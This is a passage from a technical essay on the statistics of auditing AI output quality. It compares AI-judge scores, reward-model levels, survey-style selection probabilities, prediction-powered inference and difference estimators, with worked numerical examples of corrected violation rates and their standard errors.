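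The formula is symmetrical on paper, because it is also zero when every score equals its outcome. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) describes the bias of such estimators as a product of the two models' errors, so the bias disappears if either model is correct. In an audit, though, only the selection probabilities can be made exact by design. An auditor can set each p_i to 0.05 and select outputs with a random number generator. Nobody can ensure that r̂_i equals y_i on every output, and an audit would be unnecessary if the developer already knew that it did.

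Even an excellent score falls short of that standard. If 30% of a group of outputs are violations and each output scores 0.3, every difference y_i − r̂_i is either 0.7 or −0.3. As with double machine learning in a fixed population, these differences may not cancel when the fitted probabilities are wrong. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) makes the corresponding point for large-sample theory, that methods with estimated weights need a condition on the product of the two models' errors, while its own method does not because the probabilities are known.

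When both inputs are wrong, the combined estimator can be better or worse than weighting alone. In the website survey, the factor p_i/p̂_i − 1 is 0.6 for young users and −0.6 for older ones. A score of 0.9 for the young and 0.1 for the old reduces the bias from 30 points to 6. A score that gets the groups backwards, with 0 for the young and 1 for the old, raises the bias to 60 points and the expected estimate to an impossible 110%. Waernbaum and Pazzagli (2017) derive general conditions for each case in *Model misspecification and bias for inverse probability weighting and doubly robust estimators*. They find that the combined estimator tends to have the smaller bias when the outcome model is only moderately wrong. But they advise care with the selection model, because its error enters every bias they compare.

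A simulation in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) used health survey data from a fixed population whose true answers were known. A model trained on data from before 2017 predicted outcomes such as days of exercise. Across the outcomes, the largest standardised bias was 0.049 when the researchers averaged the predictions alone and 0.006 when they corrected them with properly weighted survey answers. When they made the correction but ignored the survey weights, the largest bias was 0.104, about twice as large as with no correction.

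### What the data reveal about each kind of error

Suppose a developer's staff have labelled 500 of the 10,000 stored outputs, choosing them as they went along, so nobody knows the selection probabilities. The records still show which outputs they chose, so an analyst can fit a selection model to all 10,000 observations, 500 with Z_i = 1 and 9,500 with Z_i = 0. But only the 500 labelled outputs provide evidence about the judge's mistakes. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats this as a missing-data problem, in which AI ratings exist for every item and human ratings only for the reviewed ones. The shortage of labels is inherent in the task, because a developer with a reference label for every output would average the labels and ignore the judge.

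The analyst can't observe the selection probabilities either, only whether each unit entered the sample. But if the selection model has the right form and only a few coefficients, 10,000 of these yes-or-no observations are enough to estimate it fairly well.

An analyst can also check a selection model without looking at outcomes. Take a covariate x_i that is available for all outputs, such as the length of the conversation, and put it in place of y_i. The difference between the weighted estimate of its mean and the actual mean has the expected value

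$$E\left[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{Z_i\,x_i}{\hat p_i}\right]-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i\left(\frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}-1\right).$$

The factor in brackets also biases the estimate of interest. If the weighted sample gives an average length of 900 words and the full set averages 600, the analyst has good reason to suspect the fitted probabilities before looking at any labels.

Heng and colleagues applied this kind of check to 1,819 American students who began at either a two-year community college or a four-year college. The outcome was years of education, but the check used 20 background facts, including family income and earlier test scores. The choice of college cannot have changed these, so the true effect on each is zero. Matching and plug-in probabilities each left noticeable imbalance on several of them. With propagation over 100 re-estimates, all 20 intervals contained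 zero, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because wider intervals pass such a test more easily. Balance on recorded facts also cannot rule out selection on unrecorded ones. Still, researchers can run the test and increase the number of re-estimates without knowing how the change will affect their main result.

A learned score has no equivalent check, because nobody can compute the error r̂_i − y_i without y_i. The developer can rerun the judge, reword its instructions or add a second judge. Agreement shows that the verdicts are stable, but they could all be wrong in the same way.

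Selection probabilities and judge scores also mean different things. If an auditor selects an output with probability 0.05, the draw could have gone the other way, and a computer can repeat it any number of times. When people decide for themselves whether to answer a survey, treating their decisions as random draws is partly an assumption. In a fixed population, an output either is a violation or isn't, so a judge's score of 0.2 doesn't describe a draw that decides which. If the score is calibrated, one in five outputs with that score are violations, but that describes the group, not any single output. Some judges do give random verdicts, but averaging many runs removes that randomness and leaves the judge's average verdict, along with its bias.

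### Rewards inferred from preferences

A judge's verdict is at least meant to predict the reference label, but the scores from a reward model trained on preferences may not be on the same scale as that label. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the gap between two rewards, so adding the same number c(x) to every reward for a prompt x changes neither the predicted preferences between responses to that prompt nor the fit to the training data. This number can differ from prompt to prompt, and the average reward over a set of outputs changes by the average of c(x), which can take any value.

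Choosing a threshold does not avoid the problem. For example, if two prompts each have two responses, with rewards of 1 and −1, and a response passes when its reward is above 0, then two of the four responses pass. Adding 3 to both rewards for one prompt changes them to 4 and 2, so three of the four responses now pass, even though the predicted preferences are the same.

More preference data of the same kind doesn't identify a single reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit the data equally well even when the data are infinite. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), comparisons determine the items' values up to one common constant only if they connect all the items, directly or through a chain. In the usual training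 data, people compare only responses to the same prompt, so no comparison links one prompt with another. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that the items are typically unique prompt-response pairs, so a reward model relies on similarities between pairs to carry information from one to another.

A trained network returns a number for every output. The level of these numbers for each prompt comes from whatever else shaped the network, such as the language model from which training started. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) gives an example of how starting points differ, comparing implicit rewards derived from two families of language models on the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Relative to each other, the Llama model most favoured "Freedom" and the Gemma models most favoured "Love".

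The missing level may still carry useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested six reward models on 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each, and kept the highest-scoring 30% of responses. They then adjusted each score by subtracting the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected responses. Average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. The largest drop was for a model trained only on pairwise preferences, so its levels had been informative even though its training objective did not require them to be.

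Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small models with and without a term that matched each prompt's average reward to its average human rating. At the larger size, the models without the term ranked pairs slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), but they selected responses that people had rated 0.12 points lower. An evaluator who looked only at pairwise accuracy would have picked the worse model for selecting responses.

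Researchers need labels on single responses to fix the level. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a model that also learns how noisy each judgement is. In that model the scale is undetermined too, because multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same number changes no predicted preference. Two additional labels per response, each recording whether its quality exceeds a given threshold, determine both the reward and the noise. These labels serve much the same purpose as the reference labels in an audit.

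A learned reward also depends on the raters. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains that a higher reward implies a response is more likely to be preferred by the raters who produced the training data. Engineers and teenagers might give the same answer different rewards without either group being wrong. In a random audit, the reader affects the reference label but not the selection probability, so the evaluator has to choose a standard for the label. Chew and Williams define the true label as the one that a stated adjudication procedure would assign, and they treat ordinary coders' labels as noisy measurements of it.

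### The case for treating them alike

A good argument on the other side is that a selection probability and a learned score are both estimated inputs to a later calculation, and an analyst who treats either as known will overstate the precision of the result. The 95% plug-in intervals that Heng and colleagues built with boosted trees covered the true value only 57% to 74% of the time. Egami and colleagues simulated the corresponding mistake with labels. When they used surrogate labels that were 90% accurate as the outcome in a regression, the 95% intervals covered the true coefficient only about 40% of the time.

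Some methods also give the two inputs nearly equal roles. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) considers evaluations in which the human raters differ from the system's eventual users, for example because crowdworkers are younger or because some raters decline to rate disturbing content. The method prompts an AI judge to answer as raters of various backgrounds would, and uses these ratings to help a model predict human ones. A second model estimates weights that correct for who gave a rating. The resulting estimate is valid if either model is good enough, and cross-fitting treats both models in the same way.

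A prediction can serve some of the purposes of a selection probability. *Imputation is all you need* (2026) points out that known survey weights are essentially covariates, so an analyst can include them in the outcome model instead of weighting by them.

These arguments are right that the final interval should account for a judge's error, but they don't establish that the same procedure will do this. Guerdan and colleagues' prediction model still learns from human ratings, and they assume that raters and content with the same recorded characteristics produce the same average ratings in the evaluation as in deployment. A suitable selection model also gets closer to the true probabilities with more units, whereas scoring more outputs doesn't bring a judge closer to the reference labels. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) reports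 simulations in which judges differed in reliability but the standard model treated them as equally good. Coverage got worse as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals shrank around a biased estimate.

### Can the error in a score be regenerated?

Heng and colleagues end by asking which other estimated inputs their approach might work for. An analyst would have to be able to regenerate the input's uncertainty separately from the outcome data, then pass it through a method that is valid when the input is known, without adding assumptions about the outcomes. A learned score that stands in for the outcome doesn't meet these conditions.

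Even when the selection probabilities are known, the sample could have turned out differently. The oracle interval, which is the interval an analyst could compute from the true probabilities, measures that uncertainty. If the learned scores were known to be correct, averaging them would give the exact answer, so the oracle interval would have zero width. The regenerated scores would therefore have to account for all of the uncertainty.

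There is also no reason to expect new versions of a learned score to land near the truth. In the simplest version of propagation, Heng and colleagues draw new coefficients for the selection model from a normal distribution centred on the fitted ones, with a spread estimated from the selection data. If the model has the right form, enough draws will include one close to the true coefficients. Drawing new versions of a trained reward model requires returning to human judgements, which are outcome data, and preferences would still not determine c(x). A developer can vary a judge's prompt without using any labels, but then nothing connects the spread of the verdicts with their distance from the reference labels. Refitted scores can also all be wrong in the same direction.

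The judge's error rates come closer to meeting the conditions. Given q₀ and q₁, the developer can correct a flagged share s by computing

$$\hat\theta=\frac{s-(1-q_0)}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

If the judge catches 90% of violations and passes 95% of harmless outputs, the 12% becomes 8.2%. If it passes 98% of harmless outputs instead, the 12% becomes 11.4%. If the developer estimated these rates on an earlier labelled dataset, it could draw many plausible pairs of rates, compute an interval from each and take the union, without labelling any of the 10,000 outputs. But this works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new outputs as on the old ones, which is the kind of assumption about the new outcomes that Heng and colleagues want to avoid.

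As of early December 2026, no published work appears to apply propensity score propagation to AI judges or reward models. The two closest papers take other approaches. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines intervals from several AI judges, but each interval is for the score of an individual output, not the average over a population. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates an interval for each reward and gives uncertain rewards less influence during training.

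Propagation can still help a developer whose staff chose 500 outputs to label with unknown selection probabilities. In the combined estimator, the differences y_i − r̂_i are fixed outcomes. If ignorability and positivity hold for how staff chose the outputs, the developer can leave the judge's scores unchanged and regenerate only the selection probabilities.

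## In which parts of an AI evaluation does the design-based logic apply unchanged?

Several steps of an AI evaluation select what enters the data. An evaluator may use random numbers to choose outputs for human review, users decide whether to rate a reply, and a language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Design-based logic applies to all of these steps, but they differ in whether anyone knows the selection probabilities and in how small those probabilities get.

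### Scores that decide which outputs people review

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when a model's confidence guides human review, it also determines which correctness labels are observed. This does no harm as long as the evaluator turns the confidence into known probabilities of selection for review. Zrnic and Candès describe how to do this in *Active Statistical Inference* (2024). Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 stored outputs, a budget for about 500 human labels, and a judge that gives each output i a probability f_i of being a violation.

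1. Compute the judge's uncertainty about each output, u_i = 2 min(f_i, 1 − f_i). It is 1 when f_i is 0.5 and falls to 0 as f_i approaches 0 or 1.
2. Multiply all the uncertainties by one constant so that they add up to 500, and call the results π_i.
3. Mix them with uniform sampling, which would give every output a probability of 0.05. The final selection probability is p_i = (1 − τ)π_i + 0.05τ, where the evaluator picks τ between 0 and 1.
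4. For each output separately, let a random number decide with probability p_i whether a human labels it.
5. Put the labels, the scores and the p_i into the combined estimator, which corrects the average score by the judge's weighted errors on the labelled outputs.

The evaluator computes every p_i before anyone sees a label. If the judge is poor, the labels go to the wrong places, but the probabilities are still known, so the estimate is unbiased as long as none of them is zero. For stored outputs its variance is

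$$V=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}\,(y_i-f_i)^2.$$

For a given budget, V is smallest when p_i is proportional to the size of the judge's error, |y_i − f_i|. Nobody knows that error in advance, so Zrnic and Candès recommend using its typical size among similar outputs instead, measured as the square root of the average squared error. In their experiments, the method at best saved 80% or more of the labels a classical analysis without a model would have needed.

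### The danger of tiny probabilities

Suppose the judge gives 1,000 outputs a 0.5 probability of being violations and the other 9,000 a 0.01 probability, and both figures are right. The outputs then include 500 + 90 = 590 violations, or 5.9%. The table compares three ways of allocating the 500 labels. Its last column covers the case where the judge is overconfident and 5% of the 9,000 outputs are violations instead of 1%.

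| Sampling rule | p for unsure outputs | p for confident outputs | Standard error, judge right | Standard error, judge overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (τ = 1) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 points | 1.15 points |
| By uncertainty alone (τ = 0) | 0.42 | 0.0085 | 1.04 points | 2.28 points |
| Half and half (τ = 0.5) | 0.24 | 0.029 | 0.61 points | 1.24 points |

Sampling by uncertainty alone does worse than uniform sampling even when the judge's confidence is accurate. The typical error is about 0.1 on an output the judge is confident about and 0.5 on one it is unsure about. These errors differ by a factor of five, but the uncertainty scores differ by a factor of fifty, so the rule samples the confident outputs too rarely.

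Low review probabilities affect the interval more than the estimate. When each has a 0.0085 probability of review, all 90 violations among the confident outputs go unreviewed in 46% of draws. In those draws, the estimate is about 5.0% with an estimated standard error of 0.2 points, so the 95% interval of roughly 4.6% to 5.4% misses the true 5.9%. The estimator is still unbiased because, in other draws, each of these violations that is reviewed adds about 1.2 points. An interval based on the normal distribution therefore needs positivity as well as known probabilities. Mixing the design equally with uniform sampling reduces the chance of missing all 90 violations to 7%.

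Zrnic and Candès warn that near-zero uncertainty on an output the model gets wrong "would blow up the estimator variance". In their sequential version, where labels arrive one at a time, they set τ to 0.5 by default. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), on human review of texts that AI models have classified, gives a formula for the error. If the judge assigns probability f of a violation to a group of outputs, but the true share of violations among them is q, the average squared error is q(1 − q) + (q − f)². An evaluator who trusts the judge assumes it is f(1 − f). With f = 0.01 and q = 0.5, the typical error is 0.7, seven times what the evaluator assumes.

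Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, met this problem in a survey about a presidential candidate, where they had trained the prediction model on little data. Sampling by uncertainty was less precise than uniform sampling, although its intervals still reached the intended 90% coverage. They choose the mixture by estimating the variance that each value of τ would give. Since those estimates may also be wrong, they pick the mixture with the lowest worst-case variance over a range of possible errors. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, also call the original method brittle when uncertainty estimates are noisy, and learn a sampling rule from a restricted class of smooth rules. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) assigns more human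 annotation to demographic groups whose answers the model predicts badly, and again adds a uniform component so that no probability reaches zero.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines the shortcut of labeling only the items on which the model is least confident. Every other item then has a selection probability of zero, so weighting fails. The same happens when a monitor sends only suspicious cases to human reviewers, who can count its false alarms but not the violations it missed.

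### Score-based sampling in use

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates what share of users' views go to content that breaks a given policy. The probability of drawing an item is proportional to its number of views times its risk score plus a small constant, which ensures that low-scoring items can still be drawn. The system never uses the risk score as a label. This sampling method raised the share of violations in the samples 6- to 11-fold compared with sampling by views alone.

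In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the risk score progressively worse. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, while the intervals widened by 27% and then by 63%. Relying too heavily on the score also widened the intervals. Raising it to the fourth power made them 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. Whenever Pinterest updates the model behind the score, it runs the estimate with both the old and the new scores and checks that the two estimates agree within sampling error.

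These guarantees cover only the sampling. A language model labels the sampled items, and the estimate includes its mistakes. If 0.1% of content breaks the policy and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content, about half of the items it flags are harmless.

An evaluator who can cheaply produce more outputs must also decide how many to send to humans. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best fixed rate from the cost of a judge's rating c_g, the cost of a human rating c_h, the judge's mean squared error E, and the variance of the human ratings V_h:

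$$p=\sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{E}{V_h-E}}.$$

Humans should rate about 7% of the outputs if a judge costs a hundredth as much as a human, the variance is 0.09, and the error is 0.03. If the error is nearly as large as the variance, humans should rate everything. Varying the rate between outputs helps only when the judge is much less reliable on some outputs than on others.

A simpler design often does nearly as well. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested various designs on stored outputs that already had human labels, so the right answers were known. Its reference design sorts the outputs into ten bins by score, draws the same fraction at random from each bin, and averages the human labels with weights for bin size. On three datasets of human preferences, sampling without the bins gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than the reference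 design. With the bins, the best fixed linear correction based on the scores reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%.

Liu and colleagues then moved labels towards bins where the scores implied more uncertainty. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect on squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the system with the largest increase, answers in the top bin had scores close to 1, but humans accepted only 77% of them. The reallocation had cut that bin's labels from 25 to five. Li and colleagues' robust method, adapted to these fixed pools, beat its own uniform version for 18 of the 19 systems but beat the simple bins for only four.

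Using early labels to decide where to collect later ones can also make confidence intervals miss the truth too often. When Liu and colleagues used a pilot sample to set the number of further labels per bin and then averaged all labels in a bin equally, their 95% intervals covered the truth only 75% to 91% of the time. If a bin's pilot labels happen to agree with the scores, the bin gets few further labels, so the misleading pilot keeps a large weight in its average. Zrnic and Candès's sequential version weights each label according to its selection probability when it was drawn, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

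### Ratings and reports that users volunteer

Users also select outputs when they click thumbs up or thumbs down or report a reply, but they seldom do. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) counted ratings on about 200 turns, or 0.6%, in a chat tool for software developers. Nobody sets the probability that a user will rate or report an output, so the AI developer has to estimate it. Heng and colleagues propose propagation for this kind of missing-data problem. The AI developer uses facts known for every output, such as topic, length and country, to model which outputs get ratings, and propagation carries that model's error into the interval.

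Propagation still requires positivity and ignorability. Heng and colleagues suggest discarding any regenerated set of probabilities that contains a value below a small limit such as 0.001. If users rate 0.6% of turns on average, a group that rates a sixth as often is at that limit. Programs that call the model automatically never rate anything, so their outputs have zero probability of being rated.

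Ignorability fails if an output's quality itself affects whether users label it. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 outputs are bad, and users label 20% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. The labelled outputs then include 200 bad and 450 good ones, so 30.8% are bad, compared with 10% of all outputs. If topic, length and country are unrelated to quality and the same response rates hold in every group, 30.8% of the labelled outputs in each group are bad, and reweighting the groups still gives 30.8%. With 100 regenerated sets of probabilities, propagation would give an interval of roughly 24% to 39%, and more data would narrow it around the wrong value.

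*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) sets up the same failure with house prices by making homes above a price cutoff two, five or ten times as likely to be labelled. This violates the assumptions of every prediction-powered method the paper compares, and an analysis of only the labelled homes is also biased.

The data cannot tell the developer how large the bias is. If users label bad outputs k times as often as good ones, the true share of bad outputs in the example is

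$$\frac{200/k}{200/k+450}.$$

This gives 30.8% for k = 1, 18.2% for k = 2 and 10% for k = 4. If users are more likely to rate good replies and k is 0.5, it gives 47%. In practice, it is uncertain even whether users are more likely to rate good replies or bad ones. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) assumes that dissatisfied users of language models give more feedback. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) finds the opposite among customers of a business, where predicted satisfaction averaged 3.62 in 537 surveyed sessions and 2.91 in 8,343 unsurveyed ones. A model inferred those figures from transcripts, and nobody could check its predictions for the unsurveyed sessions because those customers gave no ratings.

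*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* assumes that, within a topic, whether users give feedback is unrelated to answer quality, and reweights the topics to their true shares. This works if dissatisfied users are overrepresented only because some topics attract both more feedback and worse answers. If dissatisfied users are also more likely to give feedback within a topic, bias remains. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, reports that 75.7% of thumbs ratings were positive in October 2024, but advises against comparing such rates directly with general traffic. It treats trends in the ratings as informative, which requires k to stay about the same over time.

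A learned score can help as a covariate in the selection model. Suppose a judge flags 80% of the bad outputs and 10% of the good ones, and whether users label an output depends only on its quality. Users label 160 bad and 45 good outputs among the 1,700 flagged, and 40 bad and 405 good among the other 8,300. Weighting the two groups separately gives an estimate of 20.7% for the share of bad outputs, which removes about half of the bias. Removing all of it in this example would require the judge's flag to separate good from bad perfectly, which would make the users' labels unnecessary.

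A random follow-up works better. Staff could label a random sample of 300 of the 9,350 outputs that users left unlabelled. About 8.6% of the sample would be bad, which implies 800 bad outputs among the 9,350. Adding the 200 that users found gives 1,000, or 10% of all outputs, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. This estimate doesn't depend on the users' response probabilities, because staff know the probabilities of their own draw. The method requires users and staff to apply the same standard.

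### Text generation as a random draw

When a language model writes, its software computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one token, and repeats. The probability of the whole output is the product of the drawn tokens' probabilities. For a fixed prompt, we can treat all the texts the model could write as the population, where each text either is a violation or isn't. The software selects one of these texts and can log the exact probability of selecting it.

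An evaluator can use this to learn about one model from the outputs of another. Suppose humans have labelled n outputs that model A wrote for a prompt, and the evaluator wants the violation rate of a newer model B. Running A's texts through B shows how probable B would have made each token. The weight of output i is

$$w_i=\frac{P_B(o_i)}{P_A(o_i)}=\prod_{t}\frac{P_B(\text{token }t\mid\text{earlier text})}{P_A(\text{token }t\mid\text{earlier text})},$$

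and the estimate is the average of w_i y_i. It is unbiased for the same reason as the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, since the probability of selection cancels:

$$E[w\,y]=\sum_{o}P_A(o)\,\frac{P_B(o)}{P_A(o)}\,y(o)=\sum_{o}P_B(o)\,y(o).$$

The evaluator doesn't need new labels, but model A must be able to produce every output that model B can. Many systems drop the least likely tokens before each draw, which sets their probability to zero. The recorded probabilities must account for this and similar settings. For an agent that uses tools, the tools' replies cancel out of the ratio of the two models' probabilities if the same request leads to the same distribution of replies under both models.

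The weights become unstable as outputs get longer. Suppose at every step A samples one of two tokens with probability 0.5 each, while B assigns them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The average squared weight is then 0.55²/0.5 + 0.45²/0.5 = 1.01 per token, and 1.01 to the power T over T tokens. Dividing the number of outputs by this average gives the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted outputs that would give an equally precise estimate. For 10,000 outputs it is about 3,700 at 100 tokens, 69 at 500 tokens, and less than one at 1,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, a handful of outputs with very large weights determine the estimate, even though the two models barely differ at any single token.

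Reweighting is safer when the evaluator can limit the weights. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) lets testers draw inputs from a distribution other than the one they care about, provided the ratio of the two probabilities is known and never exceeds a constant. A tester who picks prompts can enforce such a limit, but in the two-token example the ratio can reach 1.1 to the power T for T tokens, or about 13,800 for 100 tokens. Recorded probabilities are therefore most useful for short outputs, such as multiple-choice answers, and for models that are almost identical.

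### Stored outputs and future outputs

Suppose careful humans label all 10,000 stored outputs correctly and find 1,080 violations. As a statement about these outputs, 10.8% has no sampling error. As an estimate of how often the system produces violations, it has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.108\times0.892}{10{,}000}}\approx0.0031,$$

or about 0.3 points, if each output came from its own prompt and the prompts are independent draws from the traffic of interest. Zrnic and Candès aim at this second kind of conclusion, and their variance formula has a term for each source of error:

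$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac1N\left(\operatorname{Var}(Y)+E\left[(Y-f)^2\left(\frac1p-1\right)\right]\right).$$

The second term comes from labelling only some of the outputs, so it is zero when every p is 1. The first term remains no matter how many outputs the evaluator labels, and here it equals the square of the 0.31 points. A developer who only wants to describe the stored outputs should leave out the first term.

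The formula for the system's rate is also unreliable when counts are small. If none of 50 outputs is a violation, it gives a standard error of zero, although a system with a 5% violation rate would produce such a sample about 8% of the time. Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended standard errors of this general kind for language-model evaluations in a widely used 2024 paper. Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova replied in 2025 that these standard errors understate uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommended Bayesian intervals and other small-sample methods.

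Official guidance now calls for evaluators to specify which questions their conclusions cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, explains that the usual standard error, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives intervals that are too wide for the fixed benchmark but valid for the wider population. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the wider population.

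A model may answer the same question differently next time, so one set of stored outputs does not fully determine its accuracy on a fixed benchmark. This randomness comes from sampling the model's tokens, which an evaluator can repeat at will. Randomness in the questions is often only an assumption. Fiedler notes that generalising beyond the questions in his case study requires assuming that they represent a broader population. A developer who draws prompts at random from real traffic has a better basis for that assumption, at least for the period and users covered.

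### Several outputs from one prompt

Evaluators often collect several outputs per prompt, and these tend to resemble one another. Suppose the 10,000 outputs came from 2,000 prompts with five outputs each, and half of the variation in outcomes lies between prompts. The standard error then depends on the conclusion:

| Conclusion about | What could have turned out differently | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
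| The 10,000 stored outputs | Nothing | 0 |
| New outputs for the same 2,000 prompts | The generated text | 0.22 points |
| Outputs for new prompts from the same source | The prompts and the text | 0.54 points |

The 0.31 points from the simple formula are too large if the evaluation is repeated on the same prompts and too small if it is repeated on new ones. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as one group, and reports that on some popular tests they are over three times as large as the simple ones. Fiedler likewise resamples the same unit as the evaluation design, and when he compares two models he keeps their answers to the same question together.

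NIST's researchers use a regression model to estimate how much scores vary between questions and how much they vary between repeated answers to the same question. They compared two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models answered each question consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On a task about logical fallacies, scores varied less between questions and more between repeated answers. Extra runs per question therefore improve precision more on the fallacy task than on the table task, while extra questions improve it more on the table task.

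For an audit of stored outputs, clustering depends on how the auditor draws the sample. If a random number generator selects 400 of the 10,000 outputs individually, the standard error is about 1.5 points, however similar the outputs from one prompt are. If the auditor instead selects 80 prompts and labels all five outputs of each, the standard error is about 2.6 points for the same number of labels.

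## How can an audit with known probabilities carry the score's error into the result?

The developer who published 12% can find out how wrong that figure is by having people label a random sample of the 10,000 stored outputs. The labels show how often the judge errs in each direction. Because the developer sets every output's chance of being labelled, they can also calculate how uncertain the resulting correction is. Most methods now proposed for AI judges are versions of one survey calculation from the 1970s, and they differ mainly in how strongly they correct the judge's average.

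### The difference estimator

The calculation uses the combined estimator with known selection probabilities in place of fitted ones. It averages the scores over all outputs, which involves no sampling error, and adds a weighted estimate of the average residual, y_i − r̂_i, from the audit sample. By the earlier bias formula, the result is unbiased for any fixed score.

Claes-Magnus Cassel, Carl-Erik Särndal and Jan Wretman published this difference estimator in 1976. Dagdoug and Haziza trace the idea to William Cochran's 1942 work on regression in surveys, and credit the 1992 textbook by Särndal, Bengt Swensson and Wretman with turning it into a general approach. Survey statisticians call the approach "model-assisted" because it uses a model to improve precision but relies on random selection to guarantee validity.

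Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same estimator independently. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives confidence intervals for means, quantiles and regression coefficients that require no assumptions about the model that made the predictions. It tests the method on data from fields such as proteomics, astronomy and ecology. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026), from Amazon, extends the method to search results judged by a language model, using as few as 100 human-labelled queries alongside 10,000 unlabelled ones.

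If the auditor decides independently whether to audit each output, the variance is again the Horvitz-Thompson variance with residuals in place of outcomes. Outputs that the judge scored correctly add nothing to this variance, and a wrongly scored output adds more the smaller its chance of being audited. The judge's mistakes therefore determine the width of the interval, whereas the textbook error bar of 0.6 points did not include them.

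### The 12% after an audit

Suppose the developer randomly draws 400 of the 1,200 flagged outputs and 400 of the 8,800 unflagged ones, and careful humans label all 800.

| Group | Outputs | Labelled | Violations among them | Outputs each label stands for | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 400 | 300 | 3 | 900 |
| Unflagged | 8,800 | 400 | 8 | 22 | 176 |

Among the labelled outputs, the judge raised 100 false alarms, each with a residual of −1 and a weight of 3. It missed eight violations, each with a residual of +1 and a weight of 22. The weighted residuals add up to −300 + 176 = −124 outputs, or −1.24 percentage points, so the estimate is 12% − 1.24% = 10.76%.

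Here the auditor fixed the number of labels in each group, so the variance formula changes slightly. For a group of N_h outputs with n_h labels, let S_h² be the variance of the residuals within the group. Then

$$V=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{h}N_h^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{S_h^2}{n_h}.$$

With the audit's own figures for S_h², the standard error is 0.64 points and the 95% interval runs from about 9.5% to 12.0%. This excludes both the 8% and the 18% that were consistent with the flags alone. Independent draws with the same probabilities would raise the standard error to 0.66 points, because the number of labels in each group would also vary.

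About 89% of the variance comes from the unflagged outputs. The judge is correct on 98% of them, but there are many, and each one labelled represents 22. Labelling the remaining 800 flagged outputs would lower the standard error only to 0.60 points, while labelling 800 more unflagged outputs instead would lower it to 0.39. Developers who send only flagged cases to reviewers therefore learn mostly about the smaller source of error here.

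The interval also depends heavily on the eight missed violations, since one more or one fewer would move the estimate by 0.22 points. With so few cases, the normal approximation is rough. It gives an interval of 0.6% to 3.4% for the rate among unflagged outputs, while an exact binomial interval runs from 0.9% to 3.9%. A more careful calculation would therefore shift the overall interval up slightly.

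Labelling 800 outputs at random and ignoring the judge would give a standard error of 1.05 points. Using the judge's scores in a difference estimator on the same sample would reduce it to 0.74, and sampling the two groups separately brings it to 0.64. These standard errors are for the rate among the 10,000 stored outputs. For the system's rate on future outputs from the same source, the developer must also include the 0.31 points of variation between batches, which raises the standard error to 0.71. Mozer notes that prediction-powered inference estimates this broader rate by default, while survey statisticians estimate the rate for the stored outputs alone.

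### Scores fitted to the audit

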